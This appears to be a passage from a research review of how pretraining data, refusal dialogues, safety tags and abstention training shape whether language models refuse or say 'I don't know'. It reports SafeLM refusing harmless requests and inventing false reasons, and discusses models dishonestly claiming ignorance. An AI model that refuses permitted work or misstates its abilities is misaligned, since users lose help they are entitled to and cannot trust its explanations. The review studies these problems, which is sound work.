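The explanations don't exclude each other. Ordinary text could make a base model refuse at all, and chatbot replies could make it refuse more often and in a chatbot's words. To measure each contribution, researchers could train a small model from scratch on web pages from before November 2022, with no safety filter and no instruction data. They would then change one thing at a time:

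| Change to the corpus | Compare with | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Remove passages in which people decline requests | Removing as much other conversation | Fewer refusals |
| Add recent web pages with chatbot transcripts | The same pages without the transcripts | More refusals, in chatbot wording |
| Add instruction data that include refusals | The same data without the refusals | More refusals |
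| Remove harmful pages | Removing as many pages at random | More refusals |

The comparison for instruction data matters because even data without refusals might make a model refuse more by teaching it what an assistant is. Each test would also need harmless requests, several prompt formats, and a judge that records the stated reason for each refusal.

Wang and colleagues have shown that this kind of experiment works for a different behaviour. They gave an arbitrary word a new effect by making a fairly small change to the midtraining data of Olmo 3. In that data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning texts begin with "Okay". The researchers replaced this word with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token mix and repeated the midtraining. When they started the model's replies with "Chicken", it scored 37% on a mathematics test, compared with 2% for a model trained on the unedited mix.

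To study refusals, researchers compared a model's internal activity during its replies with its activity on training documents. Replies that began "I'm sorry" resembled documents with a paragraph beginning "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". This is weak evidence that such documents cause refusals, because the similar wording could explain the resemblance.

In the same experiment, "Okay" still affected reasoning after the researchers removed it from the midtraining data, probably because the model had learned the association earlier. Similarly, if a model has already learned to refuse from ordinary web pages, removing refusals from the last 10 billion tokens may change little. Testing the effect of ordinary text therefore requires pretraining a model from scratch, which costs far more than midtraining.

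### Refusals that claim ignorance

A model that replies "I don't know how" to a harmful request may be telling the truth. LLaMA 1 and Pythia are weak models that probably couldn't fulfill many of the requests. But if a model can explain how password-stealing emails work when a bank's security trainer asks, but claims ignorance when a fraudster asks, the claim is dishonest in the sense used here. Kissane and colleagues didn't compare replies in this way, though the test would be simple.

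The claims of incapacity suggest that a base model may partly learn admitting ignorance and declining a request as one behaviour, because the two are so closely linked in ordinary text. People who don't want to help often say that they can't, and a base model that copies their excuses will sometimes claim not to know how to do a task it could do.

Some evidence from assistants supports this. The overlap that Son and colleagues found between refusals for missing knowledge and refusals for harm seems to arise before the two reasons for refusing become distinct in the model. In one model examined closely, the shared part of the signal made words like "sorry" more likely and words like "yes" and "sure" less likely. The part specific to missing knowledge became distinct only in the last layers. Models trained to refuse harmful requests and then to admit ignorance lost much of their general ability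 and factual accuracy, while models trained in the reverse order largely kept both. The two behaviours can evidently interfere with each other in assistants, though post-training may have created the link.

At the same model size, Pythia abstained on about 2% of trivia questions when the prompt invited it to, but refused 13% of harmful requests with a plain prompt and all of them with an assistant-style one. This gap is a reason to doubt that abstaining and refusing are a single habit. Uncertainty and refusal language in pretraining data may lead models to decline only requests to do something, because trivia questions on the web are usually followed by an answer.

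If the hypothesis is right, adding admissions of ignorance to a corpus should also make a base model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. Adding refusals of harmful requests should make it say "I don't know" more often, even to questions it can answer.

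## Pretraining experiments that filter data or add refusals

Several teams have removed harmful text from pretraining data or added refusals to it, then compared the resulting models with ones trained on ordinary data. Their main measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that a model complies with. Most developers still teach refusal after pretraining. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filtering sexual content and personal data out of the language model's pretraining corpus but teaching the model its safety principles in post-training.

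### Labelling text instead of deleting it

Later work on labelled pretraining text builds on *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), in which Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens. In one experiment, they used a classifier to rate every sentence for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language) and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model still learned from the toxic sentences, but only as text that follows a "bad" marker. For example, if 2% of the sentences in a corpus were toxic, a model that predicted the unlabelled corpus well would write toxic sentences about 2% of the time, while one that predicted the labelled corpus well would write almost none after a "good" marker.

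In the experiment, text generated after a "good" marker had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for text from an ordinary model. The markers worked better when they were present throughout pretraining than when the researchers added them only for the last half or tenth. Discarding the worst documents also reduced unwanted text, but on two of the three tasks it lowered general ability more than any other method did. Korbak and colleagues list falsehoods first among the things that models copy from the web, but their three tasks concerned toxic language, personal data and code formatting.

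### How *Safety Pretraining* changed the corpus

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues changed a corpus much more thoroughly. Their models have 1.7 billion parameters and learned from educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic text. Two classifiers gave each web page a safety score from 0 to 5, and the higher of the two counted. What happened to a page depended on its score:

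| Score | Examples from the scoring rules | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing inappropriate | Kept unchanged |
| 1 to 3 | Mild swearing, medical advice without disclaimers, stereotypes | Rewritten with explanations and warnings |
| 4 to 5 | Slurs, encouragement of self-harm, instructions for crimes | Turned into refusals and moral lessons |

An 8-billion-parameter assistant rewrote the pages in styles such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a talk between friends. One original page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with little more than a caption. In the rewrite, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynchings were and why they happened. The rewritten pages total about 100 billion tokens.

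The researchers turned the most harmful pages into a dataset of dialogues called RefuseWeb. In each dialogue, one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses, gives a reason and, where appropriate, suggests an alternative. A program replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as "student" and "teacher", so the dialogues show many kinds of people refusing, not just chatbots. The researchers then had the same assistant turn the dialogues into articles about ethics, which they call moral education.

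The last addition was a warning tag, a special token that a program inserted at random into unsafe passages, at about 5% of positions. A model trained this way learns to predict the tag near harmful text. SafeBeam, a text generation method that uses these predictions, extends several candidate replies at once and at every step discards the half in which the tag is most likely to come next.

Some of these changes also affect how the corpus expresses uncertainty and inability, although the researchers did not study this. The scoring rules rate medical, legal or financial advice as less safe without a disclaimer, and the rewriting was meant to add missing disclaimers, so the rewritten pages may contain more cautious wording than the originals. The instructions for RefuseWeb tell the writing model to "clearly state the inability to fulfill the request". RefuseWeb therefore probably adds more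 refusals worded as inability to those already in ordinary text.

### What the ablation shows

To compare the changes, Maini and colleagues trained a series of models, adding one kind of text at a time. All of them then went through the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals, and after that they hardly ever complied with harmful requests. The researchers next fine-tuned the models on school maths problems. Such training is harmless, but it often weakens refusals. The attack success rates below come from this final stage:

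| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | |
| Safest pages only (score 0) | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% | −10.2 points |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% | −8.5 points |
| With moral education added | 20.0% | −5.1 points |

Warning tags and SafeBeam together lowered the rate further, to about 8%. The rate was about 30% when the researchers used the tags only during instruction tuning, so the tags were more effective when used in pretraining.

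In the paper's figures, moral education produces the smallest gain of the three additions, although the paper describes its gain as the largest. The three additions are about equally effective when measured by the share of remaining successes each one removes (23%, 25% and 20%).

Even this comparison depends on which addition came first. For example, if refusal dialogues and moral education had each lowered the rate from 33.6% to 25% when added alone to the rewritten pages, and to 20% when added together, the first one added would appear to lower the rate by more than 8 points and the second by only 5. Their effects could well overlap a lot, because the moral lessons are adapted from the refusal dialogues. Every model trained on refusals was also trained on the rewritten pages, so the results can't show whether refusals work without those pages. The researchers trained models on only four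 of the eight possible combinations of the three additions.

The published comparison of base models tests only the full package. When given the beginnings of harmful texts, the standard base model completed 44% of them and the safety-pretrained one 11%. This large difference appeared before any instruction tuning, but rewriting, refusals, moral lessons or tags could each account for most of it. The standard model also shouldn't be treated as a baseline with no refusals, since ordinary base models in *SafeEvo* (2026) refuse 15 to 48% of harmful requests without being designed to.

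The changes had little effect on general ability. Average accuracy across nine standard tests was 42.8% with raw data and 42.9% with rewriting, refusals and moral education, although accuracy on trivia questions fell from 35.2% to 33.3%.

### Why removing harmful text can backfire

The model trained only on the safest pages did worse than the one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues' explanation is that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Another possible reason is that a filter for harmful topics also removes refusals of harmful requests. The filter was so strict that even the word "damn" was enough for a score of 1. The safest pages may therefore have contained unusually few refusals as well as little harmful text.

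An experiment with toxic language supports the exposure explanation. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the amount of clean web text constant and added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive language, until they made up as much as 25% of the corpus. Adding more 4chan posts made the base models' writing more toxic. But the models also became better at recognising toxicity, and a method that shifts a model's internal activity away from toxic language worked better on them. When this method was applied, models trained with a moderate share of 4chan posts were less toxic than a model trained only on clean text. The models had about a billion parameters, and the study measured insults rather than compliance with requests, so it supports the general idea more than the specific result.

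Filtering can sometimes help models learn to refuse. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes models pretrained without the tokens that a classifier had linked to medicine. Filtering made training 7,000 times less efficient at producing medical ability in a model with 1.8 billion parameters, yet the filtered models generalised better from later refusal training than unfiltered ones did. This doesn't contradict the result for the safest pages, because that filter removed every page unsuitable for a young child, while this one removed knowledge of a single subject and left the rest of each document in place.

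### When to add the refusals

*Safety Pretraining* applied its changes throughout pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same rewritten pages, refusals and tags but varied when they were introduced. Each model had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. Three models saw only safe pages for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of training and then got the full set of interventions. A fourth saw only safe pages throughout.

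| Interventions start | Tokens left for training with them | Safety of the base model | Trivia accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the beginning | 600 billion | In between | 12.7% |
| After 20% | 480 billion | Among the safest two | 10.0% |
| After 60% | 240 billion | Among the safest two | 5.8% |
| Never | 0 | Least safe | 6.0% |

The third column shows results for ordinary text generation. With SafeBeam, the base model that had seen the interventions from the beginning was the safest, and instruction-tuned models followed the same pattern. After fine-tuning on school maths, starting the interventions about 20% of the way through pretraining gave the best results with ordinary generation, while starting them at the beginning was again best with SafeBeam.

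Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning language and general facts before it learns about safety. Otherwise it may pick up only shallow rules, which later training easily removes. SafeBeam, in contrast, relies on a precise link between the tag and harmful content, and a model has more time to learn this link if the tags are there from the start.

The design can't fully separate timing from quantity. A model that starts on the new mix 60% of the way through training gets only 240 billion tokens of it, and so about 40% as many refusals as a model that starts at the beginning. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that more intervention text did not consistently make models safer. That rules out the simplest alternative, that more is always better, but 240 to 480 billion tokens of this mix may work better than 600 billion, regardless of timing. The reply is weakest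 for SafeBeam, because the safest model with SafeBeam in all three stages of testing was the one trained on the most tagged text. To isolate timing, researchers would have to give every model the same number of refusals and vary only when they appear.

The trivia scores are another reason for care, because they show that the four models don't know the same things, so an honest version of each would say "I don't know" at a different rate. The model that had the interventions from the beginning answered about twice as many questions correctly as the one trained only on safe pages. This may be because the rewritten pages restore facts that the safe pages lack, but *Safety Pretraining* found almost no difference in trivia accuracy between raw data and safe pages.

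### A safety verdict after every passage

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) added safety verdicts to web text without changing the text itself. Each document was split into passages of up to 100 words. After each passage, a small classifier inserted a verdict of "Safe" or "Unsafe", and unsafe verdicts also included the type of harm. An end-of-text marker followed every unsafe verdict, so the model learned to stop writing there. These verdicts have a fixed format, unlike the first-person reflections on values that other researchers have added to pretraining text.

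The researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. The base model's attack success rate on the same set of harmful text beginnings that *Safety Pretraining* used was 9.89% without verdicts, 2.92% with them, and 1.01% in a variant that added a short hint about how the next passage would continue.

The rates from the two studies are hard to compare. The standard base model in *Safety Pretraining* completed 44% of these prompts, more than four times the rate of the standard model here, although both models have the same size and architecture. Differences in corpora, training length or scoring could explain the gap. The rates of 2.92% and 11% therefore don't show that verdicts work better than refusals.

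A lower rate also doesn't mean the model refuses more often. In examples from the fine-tuned version, the model writes a few words of a harmful answer, labels them unsafe and stops. This prevents harm, but the model neither declines the request nor says it lacks the knowledge to answer.

Li and colleagues also tested how much of the effect survives post-training. They used verdicts in pretraining, in post-training, in both or in neither. In one test, the reply to each harmful request already began with the first 20 characters of a compliant answer, and the model had to continue from there:

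| Verdicts in pretraining | Verdicts in post-training | Replies that tended to comply |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.2% |
| Yes | No | 65.5% |
| No | Yes | 17.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5% |

Because this experiment covers all four combinations, it avoids the earlier ablation's ordering problem. Including verdicts in the pretraining data made no difference when the post-training data lacked them, but more than halved the remaining failures when the post-training data also had them. A base model can evidently learn a useful behaviour from its corpus and then lose it during post-training. Later fine-tuning can also weaken the behaviour. Fine-tuning on school maths raised the attack success rate from 0 to about 21% without protective measures that only the model's provider could apply.

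### Why safe data can still teach unsafe behaviour

Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on a perfectly clean corpus could still combine harmless facts into a harmful answer. Suppose the corpus contains a warning that drug B can cause heart failure, and many sentences that go in the other direction, from a desired effect to a drug, such as "to lower blood pressure, take drug A". A model that has learned both the warning and the pattern can work out which drug to take to cause heart failure, even if no page in the corpus gives that answer.

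They tested this with invented drugs and effects, so that they could control exactly what a model had read. Only text that named a drug as a way to cause a dangerous effect counted as harmful. Warnings about side effects counted as safe. The models were small, with 135 million parameters, and after post-training all of them refused direct requests for harm. The researchers then measured how often the models gave the harmful answer in two harder tests, one in which the reply had already begun and one after harmless fine-tuning:

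| Treatment of the pretraining data | Reply already begun | After harmless fine-tuning | Accuracy on permitted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text removed | 30.6% | 43.2% | 73.5% |
| Harmful text rewritten as a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% | Not given here |
| All mentions of dangerous effects removed | Near 0 | Near 0 | 53.9% |
| Harmful text removed, verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75.0% |

The first row supports the argument, since these models had never read the harmful answers but could still produce them. The drop in accuracy in the third row, which Li and colleagues treat as a drawback of stricter filtering, may come entirely from questions about the removed text. One of the three kinds of permitted question asks about dangerous side effects, and the filter removed the text that answers it. If the model got all of those questions wrong and kept its accuracy on the rest, its score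 would fall from 73.5% to about 49%, below the measured 53.9%. The test therefore doesn't show that strict filtering damages a model's other knowledge.

The conclusion also depends on counting warnings about side effects as safe. This seems right for real corpora, since nobody would want to remove such warnings from medical pages. Kalai and Vempala similarly show that a model trained on a corpus without errors can still make errors. In both cases, checking every sentence of the corpus is not enough to predict what a model will write.

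### Does refusal text cause over-refusal?

A model trained on many refusals might also decline harmless requests. Maini and colleagues tested this with 300 harmless requests that concern sensitive topics or look harmful. The safety-pretrained model was somewhat more helpful than the standard one, but in their introduction they mention "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal".

Li and colleagues tested the released version of that safety-pretrained model, called SafeLM, and came to the opposite conclusion. SafeLM declined to write a travel plan for Japan in the style of Shakespeare, and it declined to write an advertisement for nappies. Over 300 everyday requests, it gave helpful replies less often than the other two models:

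| Model | Helpful replies | Preferred to a reference answer | Followed exact instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 93.7% | 23.3% | 27.4% |
| SafeLM | 88.7% | 38.0% | 13.1% |
| Pretraining with verdicts | 96.0% | 22.3% | 28.1% |

Li and colleagues attribute both SafeLM's lower helpfulness and its poor score for following exact instructions to severe over-refusal. But SafeLM also produced the best answers by the second measure, which is hard to reconcile with severe over-refusal. SafeLM also differs from the other two models in more than its pretraining text. It trained on about six times as many tokens, and its developers used different data for instruction tuning.

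The two findings can both be true because the studies compared different things. Maini and colleagues gave all their models essentially the same instruction tuning, so their comparison shows what safety pretraining adds to a given recipe. Li and colleagues compared finished models from two recipes. If the instruction tuning used by Maini and colleagues causes over-refusal, it would do so in both the standard model and SafeLM, so comparing those two models would not reveal it.

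The timing study by Sam and colleagues provides similar evidence. With a fixed recipe for instruction tuning, models that saw the interventions earlier, and therefore saw more of them, complied slightly more often with everyday requests. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more often, but more of the replies they did give were helpful. On balance, the evidence suggests that SafeLM's needless refusals come mostly from its post-training. Giving SafeLM's base model the instruction tuning that Li and colleagues used for their models would test this directly.

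The needless refusals are also a problem for honesty. In the reply about Japan, SafeLM wrote that a Shakespearean style is "not a recognized literary form". In the other reply, it wrote that it couldn't assist with creating advertisements, although the task was neither harmful nor obviously beyond it. RefuseWeb and the later instruction tuning both contain refusals that include reasons. A model that has learned to give a reason for every refusal may invent one when it has no good reason.

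### Refusing harm is not admitting ignorance

All these studies measure what a model does with harmful or toxic content, and most also check its general ability or helpfulness. None tests whether a model says "I don't know" more often when it lacks the answer. The trivia tests count only correct answers, so they can't show this.

An increase in abstention alone wouldn't show that a model had become more honest either, because the extra abstentions would have to be mostly on questions it can't answer.

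Refusal text in pretraining may also make it harder to teach abstention later. Son and colleagues found that training assistants in this order, with refusals first and abstention second, damaged them. However, their models had already finished pretraining, and their refusal data were far more concentrated than a few refusals among billions of web pages, so the same problem may not arise when refusals are added during pretraining. The models from the pretraining experiments would be suitable for checking this, since they differ in how much refusal text they saw and when.

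## Training on text that marks its own uncertainty

The most direct evidence on whether a corpus can teach a model to say "I don't know" in the right places comes from SYNTH, a machine-written corpus. Adding refusals of harmful requests to a corpus doesn't show this. About a fifth of the factual questions in SYNTH lead to something other than a confident answer. *It's All Training* (2026), by the AI company Pleias and researchers at several universities, describes the corpus and four models trained on it. An older method changes the loss instead of the text.

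### How SYNTH is built

SYNTH contains almost 80 billion tokens in eight languages, written from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a few thousand pages of recipes and practical advice. Its core is a set of factual questions with answers, which a program produces in four steps:

1. It takes a passage from an article and randomly draws the properties of a question, such as its language, its difficulty and the kind of reply it should get.
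2. A language model writes a question with these properties.
3. A search finds the most similar passage elsewhere in the source articles.
4. A second language model reads the question and both passages, then writes a reasoning trace (working notes) and an answer.

The program does this 100 times for every passage. Each time, it has an 80% chance of drawing a "positive" question, which has a confident answer. Otherwise it draws a "negative" question (10%), which should get a refusal, an "absurd" one (5%), which should get a correction, or an "ambiguous" one (5%), which should get a hedge. "Refusal" here mostly means abstention, since the aim is to stop the model from making things up. The researchers argue, and theory also predicts, that without the last three types the model would learn to always answer, because every question in the corpus would have a confident answer.

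The reasoning traces use a kind of shorthand. Special symbols mark individual claims as certain or uncertain, and others stand for logical steps and checks. An invented record might look like this, with the symbols replaced by words:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Source passage | The German chemist Gerhard Schrader discovered tabun in 1936 while looking for new insecticides. |
| Similar passage | A paragraph about the discovery of sarin |
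| Kind of question drawn | Negative |
| Question | Which university gave Schrader a prize for discovering tabun? |
| Reasoning trace | Schrader discovered tabun, 1936 (certain). Prize from a university (uncertain), no source. So: don't name one. |
| Answer | Schrader discovered tabun in 1936, but I don't know of any university prize for it. |

This design avoids part of the copying problem. A forum user's "I don't know" doesn't indicate what the rest of the corpus contains. In SYNTH, the writing model is given the source passages, so where it writes that it doesn't know, the corpus will often lack the answer too. The match isn't perfect, because another article may contain the answer and the writing model may draw on its own memory.

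The writing model also can't predict which facts the trained model will retain. It states the year 1936 with certainty because the year is in the passage, even if the trained model later fails to retain it. A model trained on SYNTH would therefore probably abstain on subjects the corpus never covers, but sound too sure about facts it has only partly learned.

### Abstention inside and outside the source articles

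The largest of the four models has 13 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion of them for each token. The researchers asked it "What do you know about...?" for 500 subjects of its source articles and for 600 subjects of other Wikipedia articles, matched for popularity. They put the same question to OLMoE, a model that uses about as many parameters per token but learned from web text and then went through ordinary post-training. A language model judged whether each reply was an abstention. It also split the replies into single claims and compared them with Wikipedia. Precision is the number of supported claims divided by the number of supported and contradicted claims, counting only replies that attempt an answer:

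| Subjects | Abstention, SYNTH model | Abstention, OLMoE | Precision, SYNTH model | Precision, OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the source articles | 20% | 1% | 82% | 83% |
| Outside them | 67% | 7% | 62% | 81% |
| Outside them, and never named in SYNTH | 74% | 12% | 55% | 78% |

The rise from 20% to 67% is the most encouraging result in the study. A model that only reproduced the corpus's overall share of admissions would abstain about equally often on both groups, so this one must be using some sign that a subject is unfamiliar. That sign could be quite shallow, since a model can learn to abstain when it meets a strange name without being able to tell which facts it has stored about a familiar one. Strange names probably aren't the whole explanation, though. The titles of about half of the outside subjects appear somewhere in SYNTH, though sometimes only as part of another name, and the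 model still abstained on 59% of those subjects.

The 20% on source articles is harder to interpret. It equals the share of training questions that should not get a confident answer, so the model may partly be copying that share. But the model trained on only about 50 billion tokens, less than one pass through the corpus, so it may have learned little about some of these subjects. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by checking what the model says about those subjects when it has to answer.

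The gap between 67% and 7% in the comparison with OLMoE is weaker evidence about honesty than it appears. The web covers many subjects outside SYNTH's source articles, so OLMoE's precision hardly drops on them and there is little reason for it to abstain. A fair comparison would use subjects absent from both models' training data, such as invented people.

Abstaining prevented many false statements. In attempted answers about the 600 outside subjects, the SYNTH model made 596 claims that Wikipedia contradicts, while OLMoE made 2,459. But the SYNTH model made only 960 supported claims, compared with OLMoE's 10,581. When the SYNTH model did attempt an answer, 38% of its checkable claims were false, twice OLMoE's share, so it should have abstained even more often, or at least hedged.

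### Do the certainty markers track accuracy?

The researchers also tested whether the models use the symbols for certainty and uncertainty sensibly. They sorted reasoning traces by which kind of symbol was more common and left out ties. They then scored the answers by the share of all claims that Wikipedia supports:

| Parameters | Mostly certain | Mostly uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 56 million | 0.17 | 0.17 |
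| 350 million | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 600 million | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 13 billion | 0.50 | 0.41 |

After an uncertain trace, the three larger models give less reliable answers and make about 15 to 20% fewer claims. The smallest model makes about 9% fewer claims, but those claims are no less accurate than its others. The paper describes the separation as cleanest in the larger models, but the biggest drop is in the model with 350 million parameters.

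The markers are a weak guide at best, since half of the largest model's claims lack support even after a mostly certain trace. Part of the gap in support between certain and uncertain traces may also come from the scoring. About 6% of all claims are remarks about the speaker, which come from the openings of abstaining replies and mostly count as neither supported nor contradicted. The researchers write that these remarks slightly narrow the gaps, but the remarks could also widen them. If half of all claims, including all of these remarks, followed uncertain traces, the remarks would make up 12% of the claims in that group. Excluding them would raise the largest model's score there from 0.41 to 0.41/0.88, or about 0.47, and remove most of the gap.

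The scores don't measure how the answers are worded. The symbols appear in the reasoning trace, which many applications hide from users. If the model writes "uncertain" there and then states the claim without hedging in its answer, those users get no warning. The study doesn't report how often this happens.

### The run without the hedged answers

To show that the 20% share causes the abstention, the researchers would have to train a second model on a version of SYNTH with only positive questions. The paper and its appendices report no such run.

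The paper reports retraining the 600-million-parameter model on the same questions and answers without any reasoning traces. Its score fell from 42.6% to 33.5% on TruthfulQA and from 45% to 35% on questions about nuclear engineering, while its recall of facts hardly changed. In this single pair of runs, the traces as a whole helped with misleading questions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the uncertainty symbols, because the traces also contain logical steps and give the model room to work. It doesn't test the effect of the 20% share either, because both versions of the corpus contain the same hedged answers. The paper also doesn't report how often the model without traces abstained.

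Two other models have the same design as the 600-million-parameter model, but one was trained on Wikipedia itself and the other on educational PDF documents. Both then received a little post-training. The researchers compared these models' accuracy with that of the SYNTH model, but they didn't compare rates of abstention, which would have been more useful here.

"Base model" also applies only loosely to the models trained on SYNTH. They had no separate post-training, but their corpus consists largely of questions, reasoning and answers, and the researchers tested them in a chat format. In effect, SYNTH moves assistant training into pretraining. Its results suggest that next-token prediction alone can teach a model to abstain. They don't show what adding the same admissions of ignorance to ordinary web pages would do.

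### A loss that rewards admitting ignorance

SYNTH places admissions of ignorance based on what the source passages contain, whereas Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, used the model's own mistakes. They added a new token, IDK, to the vocabulary of existing base models and trained the models on a billion more tokens of ordinary text. The loss rewards a model for giving IDK some probability wherever its first choice for the next token is wrong, although the text itself never contains IDK.

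The size of the reward depends on a factor λ (lambda):

λ = ½ × (1 − p(right token) / p(most likely token))

loss = −(1 − λ) × ln p(right token) − λ × ln p(IDK)

If the model already gives the correct token the highest probability, λ is zero. The loss is then the usual one plus −ln(1 − p(IDK)), which penalizes the model for putting probability on IDK.

Suppose the text reads "The chemist who discovered tabun was", the next word is "Schrader", and each name is a single token. The model prefers Haber:

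| Next token | Original probability | After moving 20 points to IDK |
|---|---|---|
| Haber | 50% | 30% |
| Schrader | 20% | 20% |
| IDK | 1% | 21% |
| All others | 29% | 29% |
| **Ordinary loss** | **1.61** | **1.61** |
| **Modified loss** | **2.51** | **1.60** |

With the original probabilities, λ is ½ × (1 − 0.20/0.50) = 0.30, and the modified loss is 0.70 × 1.61 + 0.30 × 4.61 = 2.51. Moving probability from "Haber" to IDK does not change the ordinary loss, because that depends only on the probability of "Schrader". But it reduces the modified loss by more than a third, even though the model has learned nothing new about tabun.

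Because of the factor ½, the loss never trains the model to give IDK more probability than the right token in any single case. But IDK can still become the most likely token when the model doesn't know the answer. For example, with birthdays the model has never seen, the right date varies, so the half of the reward that goes to right answers is spread over 365 dates, while the other half all goes to IDK.

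λ, which Cohen and colleagues call an uncertainty factor, measures how far the probability of the right token falls below that of the model's first choice. It is almost 0.5 when the model is confidently wrong, for example when it gives Haber 99% and Schrader, the right answer, 0.1%. It is only about 0.05 when the model is very unsure and gives Haber 11%, Schrader 10% and many other chemists a little less. The method therefore depends on the model detecting internal signs that an answer it favours may be wrong.

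The loss also treats every unpredictable word as a gap in knowledge. Nobody can know whether "She opened the" will continue with "door" or "letter", but the model learns to favour IDK there too. When the researchers tested the trained model on summaries, they had to ignore the token because it was likely to appear often in longer text. They suggest applying the loss only to certain words, such as names.

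### Fewer errors, fewer answers

The largest model in the study was Mistral-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. Recall here means the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and precision is the share of its attempted answers that are correct. The original model always answers, so for it the two are the same. The shares of wrong answers in the last two columns follow from these figures:

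| Test | Precision and recall before | Precision after | Recall after | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE (facts about people) | 48.1% | 71.1% | 40.6% | 51.9% | 16.5% |
| T-REx (Wikipedia facts) | 71.2% | 88.5% | 65.5% | 28.8% | 8.5% |
| SQuAD (facts as incomplete sentences) | 45.8% | 72.0% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 17.2% |
| TriviaQA | 52.0% | 72.5% | 52.0% | 48.0% | 19.7% |
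| PopQA (many obscure subjects) | 35.5% | 78.1% | 20.5% | 64.5% | 5.7% |

On TriviaQA, the model gave far fewer wrong answers and as many right ones. On PopQA, it abstained on about three quarters of the questions and gave over 40% fewer right answers. On multiple-choice tests, precision rose from 28% to 49% and recall fell from 28% to 21%.

The study has the kind of control that the work on SYNTH lacks. The researchers trained another copy of Mistral-7B on the same text with the ordinary loss. Its scores hardly changed, so the gains must come from the new loss and not from the additional training text.

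In a second comparison, the researchers sampled several answers from the original Mistral-7B, grouped them by meaning and kept an answer only if more than half of the samples agreed. Recall was within two percentage points of the IDK model's on every test. Precision was within four points on every test except PopQA, where the IDK model was 9 points better. Much of the information behind the token was thus already in the base model's probabilities, and the extra training made it visible in a single answer, without repeated sampling.

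The method failed on the two smallest models, which have 70 and 160 million parameters. Their initial probability for the new token was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss enormous and disrupted training. Because the problem was numerical, the failure isn't evidence that small models can't detect gaps in their knowledge.

The IDK token isn't ordinary language, so the experiment doesn't directly show how a model learns to say "I don't know" in words. Of 200 replies by the trained Mistral-7B that lacked the right answer, 16% abstained in words such as "unknown" or "mystery". Without a figure for the original model, we can't tell whether the training caused this.

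### What came after the IDK token

Cohen and colleagues suggested using their loss from the start of pretraining, but nobody seems to have published such a run. In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) instead examined the internal activity of base models. For each of 16 question sets, they trained a simple classifier to predict from that activity whether the model was about to answer correctly. On TriviaQA, where Mistral-7B answers about half the questions correctly, the classifier was right 76% of the time.

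This is evidence that the internal cue exists before any post-training, which the studies of assistants could not provide. But the cue seems to differ between subjects. A classifier trained on one question set often did little better than chance on another, although classifiers trained on one set of school mathematics questions worked well on other such sets. If the cue does differ by subject, a corpus that ties "I don't know" to missing facts about people might not teach a model to say it when it lacks facts about chemistry.

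The 2025 paper's published accuracies don't support its further conclusion that IDK training improves these predictions. The original Mistral-7B was more accurate than the IDK version on 9 of the 16 question sets, and its average accuracy was 69%, compared with 67% for the IDK version.

Most later work on abstention changes the model after pretraining. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) lists the IDK token and a similar method from 2025 among fine-tuning techniques. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes a method that places such a token after the answer instead of replacing the answer with it. This worked better than putting the token first, probably because the model can consider its own answer when judging whether it was sure. The reader still gets the answer, so the token works more like a hedge than abstention.

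Other researchers use reinforcement learning with separate rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reviews this approach. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that "abstention pretraining" before reinforcement learning can help, but the term appears to mean supervised training on examples of abstention, not a change to the pretraining corpus.

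### The closest controlled experiments

Nobody seems to have published a study that pretrains models on corpora that differ only in how often, or in what style, people hedge or say "I don't know", even in small synthetic worlds, where this would take little compute. Two fine-tuning experiments come close.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) changed only the training answers to questions that a model had no knowledge of. One version of the training data spread these answers evenly over A, B, C and D, while another split them evenly between B and C. When the trained models were later given questions they couldn't answer, their guesses followed the pattern in their training data. This suggests that how a model responds when it lacks knowledge depends on what followed unfamiliar questions in training. If pretraining works the same way, where "I don't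 know" appears in the data should matter more than how often it appears.

Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, controlled placement more directly. They invented people and facts, so that they could decide exactly what a model knew. Their method has three steps:

1. They train a small add-on to the base model Llama-3-8B on statements about invented people. The number of paraphrases of each fact determines how well the model learns it.
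2. They freeze this add-on and train a second one to answer questions. Facts with many paraphrases get a plain answer, facts with few get "I think it might be...", and facts with none get "I don't know".
3. They remove the first add-on, so that the model no longer has the invented facts, and ask it about real people and things.

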